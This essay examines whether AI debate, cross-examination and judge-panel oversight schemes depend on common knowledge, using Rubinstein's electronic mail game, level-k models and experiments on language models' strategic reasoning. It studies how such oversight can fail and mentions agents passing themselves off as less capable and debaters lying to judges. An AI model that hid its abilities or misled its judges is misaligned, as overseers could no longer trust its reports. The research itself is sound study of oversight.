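# Do AI debate and judge panels depend on common knowledge?

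## Common knowledge and the three kinds of oversight scheme

Scalable oversight is the task of supervising AI systems whose work is too long or too technical for the supervisor to check directly. Debate, cross-examination and judge panels are three methods of doing this. In each, several agents, usually AI systems, check one another so that a person or a weaker AI system can reach a true verdict about a stronger system's work. Researchers who try to prove that such a method works usually treat the agents as players in a game and show that telling the truth is a player's best choice. The proofs tend to assume that certain facts are common knowledge among the players, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on without end. Since the 1980s, game theorists have studied what happens to a game when that assumption fails slightly. Their work bears directly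 on whether the oversight methods would work outside the proofs.

### Work that the overseer cannot check

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) sorted tasks by how much a human supervisor can do. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling a picture. A person can't perform others, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip, but can still tell a good result from a bad one. With still harder tasks, answers can have flaws too subtle for the person to notice. A second AI system might point out a flaw, but the person then has to decide whether it is real, which may be just as hard.

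*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that carries out a research project in quantitative social science. The agent could calculate hundreds of statistics for different subgroups and then write its paper about the most surprising one. Even an expert would find it very hard to judge the full output directly.

Mistaken verdicts matter most when developers use them to train the system. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that a judge who rejects a good answer only withholds a reward, while one who accepts a bad answer teaches the system that flawed reasoning is acceptable.

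### Debate, cross-examination and panels as games

A game has players, a set of strategies for each player, and a payoff for each player that depends on what all of them choose. A strategy is a plan that covers every situation in which the player might have to move.

In the debate that Irving and colleagues proposed, two AI debaters see a question and each state an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a human judge reads the exchange and names a winner. The game is zero-sum. Such a debate can help a judge settle a question that would take too long to check directly, such as how many primes there are below one million. Suppose Alice says there are 78,500, when there are 78,498. She must also state how many of them lie below 500,000, and if her total is false, then her count for at least one of the two halves is false too. Bob names a half with a false count,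 Alice splits that half in turn, and after about twenty rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test. The judge only has to do some addition and one primality test, but Bob has to know at every step which half is wrong. Other debates have different moves and payoffs. In the version by Elasky and colleagues, a proposer writes a solution and a critic agrees or disagrees with it. The two speak at the same time in each round, and both can win or both can lose.

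Cross-examination adds a move to a debate and leaves the payoffs unchanged. The move lets a debater catch an opponent who reinterprets an earlier claim when attacked. For example, Alice says that a data set is "clean", and after Bob finds duplicate entries in it, she says she only meant it had no missing values. Bob can then question a copy of Alice from when she made the claim, which has seen none of the later argument. The copy has to say what "clean" meant without knowing which answer will help Alice. Bob can show the reply to the judge, and Alice loses if it contradicts her present story.

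In a judge panel, the players are the judges, human or AI. Each reviews the same piece of work or debate transcript and reports a verdict or a probability. A fixed rule, such as majority vote, combines the reports into one decision. The designer chooses the payoffs. She can reward accuracy if the truth comes out later, but often it never does. In that case, peer scoring rewards each judge according to how its report fits the others' reports. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, build a scheme of this kind for AI agents with correlated information, where what one agent has seen is evidence of what the others have seen. Panel members can all do well at once, unlike the two sides in a debate with a single winner, but under peer scoring each member's best report depends on what the rest will report.

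### Two reviewers and one flaw

Ruth and Sam are reviewing a program that an AI system has written. It may contain one flaw, a line that leaks passwords. Each reviewer works alone, and only a reviewer who has found the flaw can object. The release stops only if both object, and then each earns 1. A reviewer who objects alone loses 2, and a reviewer who stays silent gets 0. If Ruth thinks Sam will object with probability $p$, her expected payoff from objecting is $p - 2(1-p)$, which is above zero only when $p$ is more than two thirds. So even if Ruth has found the flaw, whether she should object depends on how likely she thinks Sam is to object, and Sam faces the same question about her.

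If both have found the flaw, it is mutual knowledge, meaning that each of them knows of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) explains that mutual knowledge implies nothing about what anyone thinks the others know. Ruth may well think that only she has noticed the flaw. Suppose the two then exchange notes over a connection that sometimes fails to deliver them.

| What has happened | What someone now knows | What is still missing |
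|---|---|---|
| Each has found the flaw | Ruth knows of the flaw, and so does Sam | Neither knows that the other knows |
| Ruth's note reaches Sam | Sam knows that Ruth knows | Ruth does not know that Sam knows |
| Sam's reply, "I found it too", reaches Ruth | Ruth knows that Sam knows, and that Sam knows that she knows | Sam does not know that Ruth knows that he knows |
| Ruth's receipt reaches Sam | Sam knows that Ruth knows that he knows | Ruth does not know that Sam knows that she knows that he knows |

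Each note that arrives adds one level of knowledge. Common knowledge requires every level, so no finite number of notes produces it. (The electronic mail game is a puzzle about whether a long chain of notes is at least enough for the two reviewers to act together.) A chairman can produce common knowledge immediately by reading the offending line aloud with both reviewers in the room.

Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, gives the standard formal version. List the possible states of the world. Each agent $i$ sorts the states into cells and cannot tell apart two states in the same cell. Agent $i$ knows that an event $A$ has occurred if every state in the agent's current cell belongs to $A$. Write $K_i(A)$ for the set of states in which that is so. Then

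$$K(A)=\bigcap_i K_i(A), \qquad K^m(A)=K(K^{m-1}(A)), \qquad CK(A)=\bigcap_{m\ge 1}K^m(A),$$

where $K^1(A)=K(A)$ is mutual knowledge of $A$, $K^m(A)$ is mutual knowledge at level $m$, and $CK(A)$ is common knowledge.

Before Ruth and Sam exchange any notes, there are five possible states: there is no flaw, both have found the flaw, only Ruth has found it, only Sam has found it, or there is a flaw that neither has found. Ruth knows of the flaw in "both" and "only Ruth", but she cannot tell those two states apart. Sam knows of it in "both" and "only Sam". Mutual knowledge of the flaw therefore holds only in "both". The second level, where both know that both know, holds in no state, because even in "both" Ruth cannot rule out "only Ruth".

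Liang gives an equivalent definition of common knowledge that shows how finite minds can have it. An event is evident if it cannot occur without everyone knowing that it has. A fact is common knowledge when an evident event has occurred that guarantees that everyone knows the fact. The chairman's reading aloud is an evident event, so neither reviewer has to think through an endless list of levels.

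### Beliefs, types and the common prior

Knowledge in this sense is always true. Belief need not be, and it comes in degrees. Suppose that half of all such programs have the flaw, and that a reviewer who looks at a flawed program finds the flaw 80% of the time, independently of the other reviewer. A reviewer who has found nothing then puts the chance of a flaw at

$$\frac{0.5\times 0.2}{0.5\times 0.2+0.5}=\frac{1}{6}.$$

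A higher-order belief is a belief about what another agent believes, or about what that agent believes others believe. Ruth has found the flaw, so her first-order belief is certainty that it exists. Her second-order belief gives probability 0.8 to Sam being certain too and 0.2 to him thinking the chance of a flaw is one sixth. Her third-order belief is about what Sam believes about her. If he has found the flaw, he gives probability 0.8 to her having found it, and if he hasn't, he gives it 2/15.

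Such a hierarchy has no end, so it can't be written out in full. In the 1960s the economist John Harsanyi avoided this problem by introducing types. A type is a full description of an agent's private information, preferences and beliefs about the others. Ruth has two possible types here, "found it" and "found nothing", and so does Sam. Each type assigns probabilities to the other reviewer's types, and those few probabilities determine every level of the hierarchy. For AI agents the description has to be richer. In the multi-agent model of Bergemann and colleagues, a type covers the actions the agent can take, its payoffs, and its beliefs about the state of the world and about the other agents' types.

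Ruth and Sam have a common prior because they agreed on the one half and the 80% before either looked at the program. They differ later only in what they have seen. If Sam had thought from the start that Ruth misses most flaws, and Ruth had thought she was careful, they would not have had a common prior. A common prior is a strong assumption. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two agents share a prior and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Bergemann and colleagues don't assume a common prior, which seems wise for AI systems from different developers.

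The model also implicitly assumes that both reviewers know the list of states, how the other sorts them into cells, and the 80%. Liang notes that this assumption is weaker than it looks, because a modeller can always add states. If Ruth is unsure how diligent Sam is, "diligent Sam" and "lazy Sam" become separate states.

One can question whether an AI system has beliefs or preferences at all. Bergemann and colleagues read preferences merely as shorthand for coherent behaviour, and one can read beliefs the same way. They concede that current systems may lack sophisticated higher-order beliefs and that researchers disagree on this point.

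### What an agent has to believe in order to play its part

Claims that a scheme "works" rest on different solution concepts, and these differ greatly in how much one agent must believe about another.

A dominant strategy does at least as well as any other strategy, whatever the other agents do. An agent with a dominant strategy needs to know its own payoffs, but it does not need a view about the others' aims, competence or beliefs. If Ruth's pay depended only on whether her objection was correct, objecting would be dominant for her once she had found the flaw. Under the actual rules it is not dominant, because she loses out if she objects alone. In the literature on debate, the term has a slightly different sense. Li and colleagues, for example, use it for an honest strategy that wins against every opponent.

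A game is zero-sum if whatever one player gains the other loses. This property of the payoffs reduces what each player needs to believe about the other. A debater who knows that the game is zero-sum can infer the opponent's preferences from its own. John von Neumann also proved in 1928 that in any finite two-player zero-sum game, each player has a strategy, possibly a randomised one, that guarantees at least a certain average payoff against every opponent. A debater can play such a strategy without predicting the opponent, but it has to know the payoffs, which in a debate means knowing how the judge will decide.

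In a Nash equilibrium, no agent gains by changing its own strategy alone. Ruth and Sam have at least two such equilibria. In one, each objects after finding the flaw, because Ruth then gives probability 0.8 to Sam's objecting, which is above two thirds, and Sam reasons likewise about her. In the other, both stay silent whatever they find. Ruth needs a correct forecast of Sam's strategy to play her part in either. Common knowledge of the payoffs, and even of both reviewers' rationality, does not give her that forecast, because a rational reviewer will object if she expects her partner to object and stay silent if she expects silence.

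Two players' forecasts of each other form a Nash equilibrium if each player knows the payoffs, knows that the other is rational and knows what the other expects. For three or more players, the standard result also requires a common prior and forecasts that are common knowledge, so equilibrium is harder to guarantee for a panel of three judges than for a pair of debaters. Irving and colleagues hope that debaters trained against copies of themselves will settle near a Nash equilibrium without reasoning their way to it. But a debater trained this way forecasts from habit, and there is no reason to expect its forecasts to be right about an opponent unlike those it met in training.

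A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium that remains one from every point in a sequential game, including points that play never reaches. The extra condition rules out empty threats. Suppose Sam announces that he will reject any long report unread, although he would be worse off rejecting one than reading it. An AI system that believes him submits a short report, and neither of them gains by changing strategy alone. This is a Nash equilibrium but not a subgame-perfect one, because Sam would do better to read a long report if one arrived.

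Players find a subgame-perfect equilibrium by reasoning backwards from the last move, and longer games require more layers of belief about what the other players know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with four alternating moves. The first player has to know that the second knows that the first knows that the second is rational, and her knowledge of what the second knows about the game must go even deeper. Several game theorists, including Cristina Bicchieri, have argued that too much knowledge is also a problem. A player who finds herself at a point that rational players would never reach has learned that something she assumed is false, and it is unclear what she should then expect.

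A Stackelberg guarantee is a promise about replies: for every strategy to which the first agent commits itself, the second has a winning reply. The reply may depend on the strategy. The contrast with a strategy that wins against everyone lies in the order of two quantifiers:

$$\exists\, b\ \forall\, a:\ b \text{ beats } a \qquad\text{against}\qquad \forall\, a\ \exists\, b:\ b \text{ beats } a.$$

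Rock, paper, scissors satisfies the condition on the right but not the one on the left, since every fixed choice has a reply that beats it. The replying agent therefore has to know the other's strategy, or have practiced against it enough to find the winning reply. The agent that commits first has to believe that this reply will come, or it may think dishonesty is worth trying. Li and colleagues call this kind of guarantee much weaker than dominance and say that training toward a dominant strategy is more stable in practice.

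### Four things that might be common knowledge

The phrase "common knowledge of the game" is too imprecise for judging oversight schemes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015), Harsanyi argued that all uncertainty about the structure of a game comes down to uncertainty about payoffs. This simplifies the mathematics, but a designer can publish the rules even when she does not know an AI system's aims and so cannot publish those. It helps to distinguish four things.

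1. The rules: who moves when, what each agent may say or ask, how the reports turn into a verdict and the verdict into a reward. Li and colleagues assume that all parties agree at the start on the procedure that combines the answers to smaller questions into an answer to the main one. This is the easiest of the four to make common knowledge, since the designer can show every agent the same text and tell each that the others have it too.

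2. The true answer, or the evidence for it. Ruth and Sam's trouble was of this kind. In the experiments of Elasky and colleagues the judge sees both the problem and the proposed solution, while in some earlier experiments by others only the debaters could read the passage in dispute. Irving and colleagues add that the evidence debaters reveal must be impossible to fake: nobody can usefully debate how a coin landed if the coin stays covered.

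3. The judge's way of deciding. Li and colleagues model human judgement as an oracle, a source of fixed yes-or-no answers that the debaters and the judge can all consult, so a debater can find out beforehand what the judge would say to any single question. Real judges are less transparent. Elasky and colleagues found that some AI judges check a critic's objection for themselves and others merely report it as testimony. A debater who does not know which sort it faces does not know its own payoffs.

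4. The agents' aims and abilities. A proof may assume that each debater wants only to win and can find any flaw in the other's case. Bergemann and colleagues start from the opposite position, with a designer who knows neither what the agents want nor what they can do, and with capable agents that can pass themselves off as less capable ones. In the prime-counting debate Bob has to be able to spot the false half. Whether Alice tries a lie may depend on whether she thinks he can.

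Liang asks whether, in games generally, predictions that assume common knowledge still hold approximately without it. For oversight, the question is whether a scheme that gives true verdicts in equilibrium when all four things are common knowledge still does so when one of them is only almost common knowledge and the other three are unchanged. "Almost" might mean that everyone knows the fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on, but only up to the tenth level. It might also mean that everyone thinks the fact 99% likely, thinks it 99% likely that everyone does, and so on. Game theorists call this second condition common p-belief.

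More exactly, for any error rate $\delta$ the overseer will accept, is there some $\varepsilon > 0$ such that the verdict is true with probability at least $1-\delta$ whenever the agents' doubt is less than $\varepsilon$? The question has a weaker and a stronger version, because a game can have several equilibria, as Ruth and Sam's does. The weaker version requires only that at least one equilibrium with true verdicts remains when the agents have this doubt. The stronger version requires every equilibrium to give true verdicts, including any new ones the doubt creates, so that the agents don't mislead the judge in any of them.

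## The electronic mail game

In 1989 the economist Ariel Rubinstein published a game in which even the weaker version of that requirement fails. Two players gain if they act together, and when the facts are common knowledge, the game has an equilibrium in which they do. When Rubinstein replaced common knowledge with a finite chain of "I know that you know", that equilibrium no longer existed, however long the chain was.

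### Two generals and an unreliable messenger

The game grew out of the coordinated attack problem in computer science. Two generals are camped on opposite hills, with an enemy in the valley between them. If both attack at once they win, but a general who attacks alone faces disaster. They can communicate only by sending a messenger through the enemy's camp, and he may not get through. According to *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (2026), Jim Gray formalised the problem in 1978, and it was the first problem in distributed computing to be proved unsolvable. The problem arises in databases and networks when several machines have to act together over links that can fail.

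The classic proof works backwards from the last message. Suppose the generals have a plan to attack after a fixed number of messages, and the plan never leaves one of them attacking alone. The sender of the last message can't tell whether it arrived, so he attacks either way. The receiver must then attack even if it doesn't arrive, or the sender would be alone. So the last message makes no difference and the generals could drop it. The same reasoning applies to the message before it, and so on, until the generals attack without exchanging any messages.

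Lederman (2017), in *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge*, reaches the same conclusion from assumptions about belief. Suppose that a general attacks only if he believes the other will, and that a general who attacks believes that he is attacking. If both attack, each then believes that both will. If the generals also have common belief that they both meet these conditions, each can work out that the other believes that both will attack, that the other believes that he believes it, and so on. They therefore both attack only if they have common belief that both will, which no number of messages gives them.

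Each of these generals will attack only if he believes outright that the other will, so their failure to attack is fairly easy to dismiss. Rubinstein's players, by contrast, only want a good average payoff.

### The payoffs and the messages

Each of two players chooses A or B without seeing the other's choice. The state of the world is *a* with probability $1-p$ and *b* with probability $p$, where $p$ is below one half. The tables give player 1's payoff first. Both $M$ and $L$ are positive, and $L$ is larger than $M$, so in state *b* choosing B is worthwhile only if the other player is more likely than not to choose B too.

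| State *a* | Player 2 chooses A | Player 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses A | $M,\ M$ | $0,\ -L$ |
| Player 1 chooses B | $-L,\ 0$ | $0,\ 0$ |

| State *b* | Player 2 chooses A | Player 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses A | $0,\ 0$ | $0,\ -L$ |
| Player 1 chooses B | $-L,\ 0$ | $M,\ M$ |

A is the safe action, because a player who chooses it never gets less than zero. B earns $M$ only in state *b* and only if the other player also chooses it. A player who chooses B alone loses $L$. With $M=1$ and $L=2$, the second table has the payoffs Ruth and Sam faced, where B meant objecting and A meant staying silent. If the state were common knowledge, the players could both choose A in state *a* and B in state *b*, and earn $M$ every time.

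But only player 1 learns the state. In state *b*, and only then, her computer sends an email to player 2's computer. Each computer automatically confirms every email it receives, including confirmations. Each email has the same small chance $\varepsilon$ of getting lost, independently of the others, so the exchange eventually stops. The players can't interfere with it. Once it has stopped, each player sees how many emails their own computer sent, and then both make their choices.

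With $p=0.4$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the list of possibilities begins like this:

| Player 1's screen | Player 2's screen | What has happened | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | State *a*, so no email | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0 | State *b*; the first email got lost | 0.004 |
| 1 | 1 | State *b*; the first confirmation got lost | 0.00396 |
| 2 | 1 | State *b*; player 1's second email got lost | 0.00392 |
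| 2 | 2 | State *b*; player 2's second email got lost | 0.00388 |

Each email that arrives adds one level of knowledge, as with Ruth and Sam's notes. If player 1 sees a 2, for instance, she knows that player 2 knows that she knows the state is *b*, which is a chain of three clauses. In general, when player 1's screen shows $t$, her chain has $2t-1$ clauses, and when player 2's screen shows $t$, his chain has $2t$. In state *b* the computers send 100 emails on average, counting the one that goes missing, so the chains are usually long, but they never reach common knowledge.

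### Why both players choose A at every number

The proof below follows Liang's notes, with $M=1$, $L=2$, $p=0.4$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$. It assumes that player 1 chooses A in state *a*. Under Rubinstein's payoffs, A is never worse for her than B in that state, although the two tie if player 2 chooses B. Lederman uses a variant in which a player who chooses B in state *a* loses 2 whatever the other player does, which removes the tie and the need for the assumption.

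1. Player 1 sees 0. The state is *a*, and she chooses A.

2. Player 2 sees 0. Either the state is *a* or the first email got lost, and he gives the former a probability of $0.6/0.604$, or about 0.993. Player 1 chooses A in that case. Even if he felt sure that she would choose B in the other case, B would pay him at most $-2(0.993)+0.007$, or about $-1.98$. A pays at least 0.99, so he chooses A.

3. Player 1 sees 1. She knows that the state is *b*, so A pays her exactly 0. Either her email got lost and player 2 sees 0, or it arrived, his confirmation got lost and he sees 1. The probability that her email got lost is

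$$z=\frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon+(1-\varepsilon)\varepsilon}=\frac{1}{2-\varepsilon}\approx 0.5025.$$

In that case he chooses A, by step 2. Even if he would certainly choose B otherwise, her expected payoff from B is at most $-2(0.5025)+0.4975$, or about $-0.51$, so she chooses A.

4. Player 2 sees 1. He knows that the state is *b*. The chance that his confirmation got lost is again 0.5025, and in that case player 1 sees 1 and chooses A, by step 3. So B pays him at most $-0.51$ too, and he chooses A.

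5. Every higher number repeats the argument. A player's latest email is slightly more likely to have got lost than to have arrived. If it got lost, the other player sees a number at which the proof has already established A. B therefore pays at most $-zL+(1-z)M$, which is below zero because $z$ is above one half and $L$ is larger than $M$.

When a player's last email gets no reply, that email was probably lost, even if the connection delivers 99 emails in 100. Silence has two explanations: the email was lost, with probability $\varepsilon$, or it arrived and the reply was lost, with probability $(1-\varepsilon)\varepsilon$. The second is always slightly less likely, however good the connection. The expected payoff from B is at most $-0.58$ when $\varepsilon$ is one in ten, and still at most $-0.50$ when $\varepsilon$ is one in a million.

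The proof also depends little on the probabilities of the two states. Vanderschraaf and Sillari (2022), in *Rubinstein's Proof*, use probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, a gain of 2 and a loss of 4, and find that B yields less than $-1$ wherever a player knows that the state is *b*. The prior matters only in step 2, and with $\varepsilon=0.01$ the proof would still hold if state *b* had a probability of 90%.

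### Two changes that make B possible again

Rubinstein himself qualified the result in two ways. One concerns a publicly known cap on the number of messages. Suppose both players know that player 1's computer sends a single email in state *b* and that no confirmations follow. Then there is an equilibrium in which player 1 chooses B in state *b* and player 2 chooses B if the email arrives, because he then knows both the state and her choice. She runs a 1% risk of choosing B alone, so her average payoff in state *b* is $0.99-2(0.01)=0.97$. His is 0.99, because he chooses A and gets 0 when the email is lost.

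When player 1 sees a 1 in the original game, she has sent the same email over the same connection as under the cap. But in the original game she was due a confirmation, and not receiving one raises the chance that her email got lost from 1% to just over 50%. Under the cap no reply was due, so she learns nothing from the silence.

When the number of emails is capped, a higher cap makes coordination on B less likely. With a cap of ten, the steps of the proof still apply to every player who was due another email and didn't get it. Only a player who has sent or received the tenth email can sensibly choose B, so the two can coordinate on B only if all ten emails arrive, which happens about 90% of the time. With a cap of one, the figure is 99%. Even then, coordination on B isn't guaranteed, because both players always choosing A is still an equilibrium.

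The other change is to the payoffs. Suppose both players lose $L$ when their choices differ, instead of only the player who chose B. Suppose also that each player chooses B on seeing 1 or more. When player 1 sees 1, player 2 sees 0 and chooses A with probability 0.5025, and otherwise sees 1 and chooses B. Her expected payoff from B is about $-0.51$, as before. But her expected payoff from A is now $-2(0.4975)$, or about $-1.00$, since she loses 2 whenever he chooses B. She therefore prefers B, and the proof stops at step 3. At higher numbers, each player is certain that the other has seen at least 1, so B gives the full payoff of 1.

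Rubinstein's proof requires an action that protects a player whatever the other player does. Many oversight schemes offer one, such as abstaining or agreeing with the majority, and two judges on a panel can face the same calculation.

### Seventeen messages

With these numbers, player 1 sees 17 or more about 72% of the time in state *b*. Her chain of knowledge then has at least 33 clauses. It is very hard to believe that anybody in that position would choose A because the 34th was missing. Lederman imagines the generals explaining to the Queen that "with only seventeen messages, we just weren't ready to attack". Rubinstein also found this hard to believe and called the example paradoxical. He suggested that the formal analysis relies on mathematical induction, which people don't use when deciding what to do.

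Experiments support the objection, at least for beginners. *Depth of Reasoning and Higher Order Beliefs* (Strzalecki, 2014) discusses trials of a version of the game that the economist Colin Camerer described in 2003. In the early rounds very few people played safe, and nobody did after seeing six or more messages. But when the same people played again with new partners, they wanted more messages before taking the risk. Eventually they wanted more than the experiment allowed, and coordination became impossible.

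Those later rounds make the theorem harder to dismiss. The experiment capped the number of messages, so a better equilibrium was available, but the players drifted into a worse one. Strzalecki mentions evidence that people behave differently in similar coordination games, so the drift may not be general. Still, developers train AI systems over many thousands of rounds, so experienced players may be a better guide to these systems than first-time players.

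Lederman answers two ways of defending the theorem. The first is to call the early players irrational. He replies that ordinary coordination has the same structure as the game, so much everyday behavior would be irrational too. The second is to suppose that people lose track after five or six messages and simply take common knowledge for granted. Lederman accepts that some people do, but points out that a careful general could see exactly where the chain of "he knows that I know" ends and still attack. After receiving his fourth message, this general knows that the other has received three. He thinks any sensible person would attack after three, so he attacks. If that is reasonable, one of the proof's premises is false, and there are two good candidates.

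### Players who reason only a few steps ahead

Strzalecki drops the assumption that players can reason without limit. In a level-*k* model, a level-0 player follows some fixed habit without thinking about the other player. A level-1 player chooses the best reply to level 0, and a player at any higher level replies to opponents at lower levels. Strzalecki's payoffs in state *b* are the ones used above, a gain of 1 and a loss of 2. Suppose level 0 always chooses B.

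A level-1 player 1 chooses A when she sees 0, since the state is then *a*, and B at every higher number. A level-1 player 2 does the same. A level-2 player 1 who sees 1 faces an opponent who sees either 0 or 1. If he is at level 0, he chooses B in both cases, but if he is at level 1, he chooses A when he sees 0. Her best choice depends on which level she thinks he is at.

Suppose first that every player believes the opponent to be exactly one level lower. Each extra level of reasoning then carries the proof one step further. A level-*k* player 1 chooses B only if her number exceeds $k/2$, and a level-*k* player 2 only if his exceeds $(k-1)/2$. Player 1 would have to be at level 34 or above to play safe at 17, which explains the intuition that nobody would. But whatever the number, players at a high enough level still play safe, as Rubinstein concluded.

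It doesn't return if players spread their beliefs more widely over the lower levels. Take a player who thinks that only the most sophisticated opponents she can imagine would choose A, and that they would do so only at the lower of the two numbers the opponent might be seeing. If she gives probability $q$ to facing such an opponent, B pays her

$$(1-zq)-2zq=1-3zq,$$

which is positive whenever $q$ is below $(2-\varepsilon)/3$, or about 0.66. Strzalecki proves that if beliefs of this sort interrupt the argument at some level, then there is an equilibrium and a number of messages from which every player, at whatever level, chooses B. Some players can even have unlimited powers of reasoning, provided that they make up less than a third of the population and know their own share. Players can be very clever without harm if they don't expect everybody else to be as clever.

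The result depends on how level-0 players behave. If they always choose A, so does everyone above them, and if they choose at random, the result requires them to favour B by more than two to one. They may instead wait for a large number of messages before switching to B, and then even their behaviour can be rational. It seems natural that a simple human player with lots of confirmations would go ahead. An AI system's corresponding habit would come from its training, and a system trained to be cautious might well have the wrong one.

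Strzalecki also draws a lesson for people who design rules. A designer who worries about common knowledge usually looks for rules that work whatever the players believe about one another's beliefs. If players reason only to a limited depth, the designer can worry less about those beliefs but has to consider what the least sophisticated players will do. This matters most for new rules, because nobody has had practice with them, so it applies to any oversight scheme when it is first introduced.

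### Players who doubt each other's rationality

Lederman drops the assumption that the players have common belief in each other's rationality, without changing how well they can reason. Each general may think it possible that the other is a fanatic who will attack regardless, or that the other believes him to be one. Lederman shows that, for any finite number of levels, the generals can believe each other rational up to that level and still attack, without common belief that they will.

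For the electronic mail game, Lederman builds an example with $\varepsilon=0.1$, a gain of 1, a loss of 2 and two possible types for each player:

- The reckless type of player 1 chooses B as soon as she sees a 1, although she expects to lose $11/19$ (about 0.58) by doing so.
- The bolder type of player 2 thinks it 60% likely that he faces her. When he sees a 1, he puts the chance that player 1 chooses B at $15/19$, so B earns him $15/19-2(4/19)=7/19$, or about 0.37. Choosing B is rational for him.
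- The cautious types of both players choose B only when they see 2 or more. Player 1's cautious type thinks it 60% likely that she faces the bolder type of player 2, and at 2 she expects to earn the same $7/19$. Player 2's cautious type is certain that he faces hers, and choosing B at 2 is rational for him as well.

Suppose that both players are in fact the cautious types. Both are rational, and each is certain that the other is rational. Yet they choose B after a couple of messages, because player 2 knows that player 1 thinks player 2 might suspect player 1 of being reckless. Lederman notes that adding more types can move the reckless type as far up the chain of beliefs as one likes.

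Both replies accept the proof but reject a premise about what players think of each other. Rubinstein's result applies to players who are only almost certain of the facts but have perfect common certainty of each other's rationality, which is a strange combination. Lederman points out that generals with some doubt about each other's rationality can coordinate in cases where generals with common knowledge of it can't. In AI oversight, a developer who convinced a group of agents that they were all flawless reasoners could therefore make it harder for them to act together on a shared finding.

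Still, the replies offer a designer little security, because they show that players can coordinate if they hold certain beliefs about reckless or simple-minded players, and a designer seldom knows whether her agents hold those beliefs.

### How deeply language models reason about one another

There is little evidence about how many levels AI systems reach in practice. The 2025 and 2026 experiments described here used other games, without emails that could get lost, and newer models have since replaced many of those tested.

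*Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) provides the clearest measurements. It uses games in which each level of reasoning leads to a different choice, so the choice reveals the level. In one game, each of two players asks for a whole number between 50 and 70 and receives that amount, plus a bonus of 24 for asking for exactly 2 less than the other player, or 8 for asking for exactly 1 less. A level-0 player asks for 70, a level-1 player for 68, a level-2 player for 66, and so on. Four models played four such games against opponents at levels 0 to 9, so the right answer required between one and ten levels of reasoning.

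When the prompt described the opponent's level, three of the models (Qwen 3.6 27B, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek v4 Pro) gave exactly the right answer in 71% to 93% of trials, depending on the game. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in only 41% to 54%, mainly because it stopped one level short beyond level 4, though the steps it did take were correct. By comparison, the earlier studies of people that Zhang and Sarkar cite looked for depths of about four at most.

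The models did much worse when they had to work out the opponent's level from 30 of its past moves. All four models still scored above 80% in the game just described, but they fell to between 10% and 18% in an auction game and to under 3% in a bargaining game. Players of the electronic mail game aren't told how deeply the other one thinks either. Against opponents who weren't reasoning at all, the models often reasoned several levels too far. None of the four games is about acting together, so the scores don't show whether a model would choose B.

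Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025) did include coordination games in *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory*. They ran 22 older models 30 times on each game and estimated an average reasoning level from the choices. One of the games was a stag hunt, in which two players do best by taking a risk together but can each take a smaller, safe payoff alone, much as in state *b*. The estimates ranged from about 0.2 for the weakest models to 3.55 for GPT-o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. GPT-o1 scored 2.8 in the basic version and 0.63 when the payoffs were higher, which is hard to explain if its depth of reasoning is fixed.

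Such estimates are shaky in any case, because with only two possible actions, players at many different levels will make the same choice. *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games* (2026) finds the same problem in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where experimenters can't clearly distinguish one level from another, or level-*k* reasoning from other kinds of behaviour, unless they ask for players' beliefs as well as observing their strategy choices. Some models may hardly respond to the other players. In the guessing and public goods games of *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), smaller models played at a fixed level whatever the others did.

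The word game in *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to Rubinstein's problem, because success depends on keeping track of who knows what. Two copies of a model each receive a profession and must pick the same word from a list of four without communicating. If the players are a tailor and a surgeon and the words are "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches", the sensible choice depends on what they know about each other. If both know both professions, it is "stitches", which suits both. If only the tailor knows the other's profession, it is "scalpel". If neither knows the other's profession, only the neutral "bicycle" makes sense. Both players were told in their prompts who knew what.

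Across 1,260 games with 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro made the sensible match almost every time in the first two conditions. Most other models made it in only 20% to 30% of games in the one-sided condition. When neither player knew the other's profession, even Gemini 3.1 Pro did poorly unless the prompt told it to think about what the other player knew. In their written reasoning, the models often treated something that only one player knew as if both knew it. That is a mistake at the second level of knowledge, whereas a number on the screen in Rubinstein's game can stand for thirty levels. The test used only ten scenarios, though, and another AI model classified the errors.

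Problems also arise in larger groups. In *Recursive Reasoning or Statistical Extrapolation?*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) put 50 GPT-5 agents in a game where each decides whether to pay to join a project that is worth more the more others join. They compared the number who joined at six different prices with the equilibrium prediction. When the agents had no record of earlier rounds and others' choices mattered little, the prediction explained 85% of the variation. When others' choices mattered three times as much, it explained 33%. Adding a record of earlier rounds raised that figure a lot if prices had moved steadily in one direction, but left it at about a third in one sequence where prices jumped up and down. Liu and colleagues therefore suspect that the agents were extending trends rather than thinking about one another. They acknowledge that closeness to equilibrium is only an indirect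 sign of how deeply an agent reasons.

Models can also coordinate without working through levels of reasoning about each other. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told each of 13 models that its counterpart was running the same model and had them play about 53,000 one-round games without messages. On a scale where 0 is the worst symmetric equilibrium and 1 is the best joint outcome, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1.00 in five of seven kinds of two-player game. A model told that it is playing a copy of itself can use its own choice to predict its counterpart's. This approach worked poorly in groups of four to six, where the best score on the coordination game was 0.13 with two possible actions and below zero with three, although the researchers left the two strongest models out of the group games to save money. It also works less well when the copies have different information,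 as Rubinstein's players always do.

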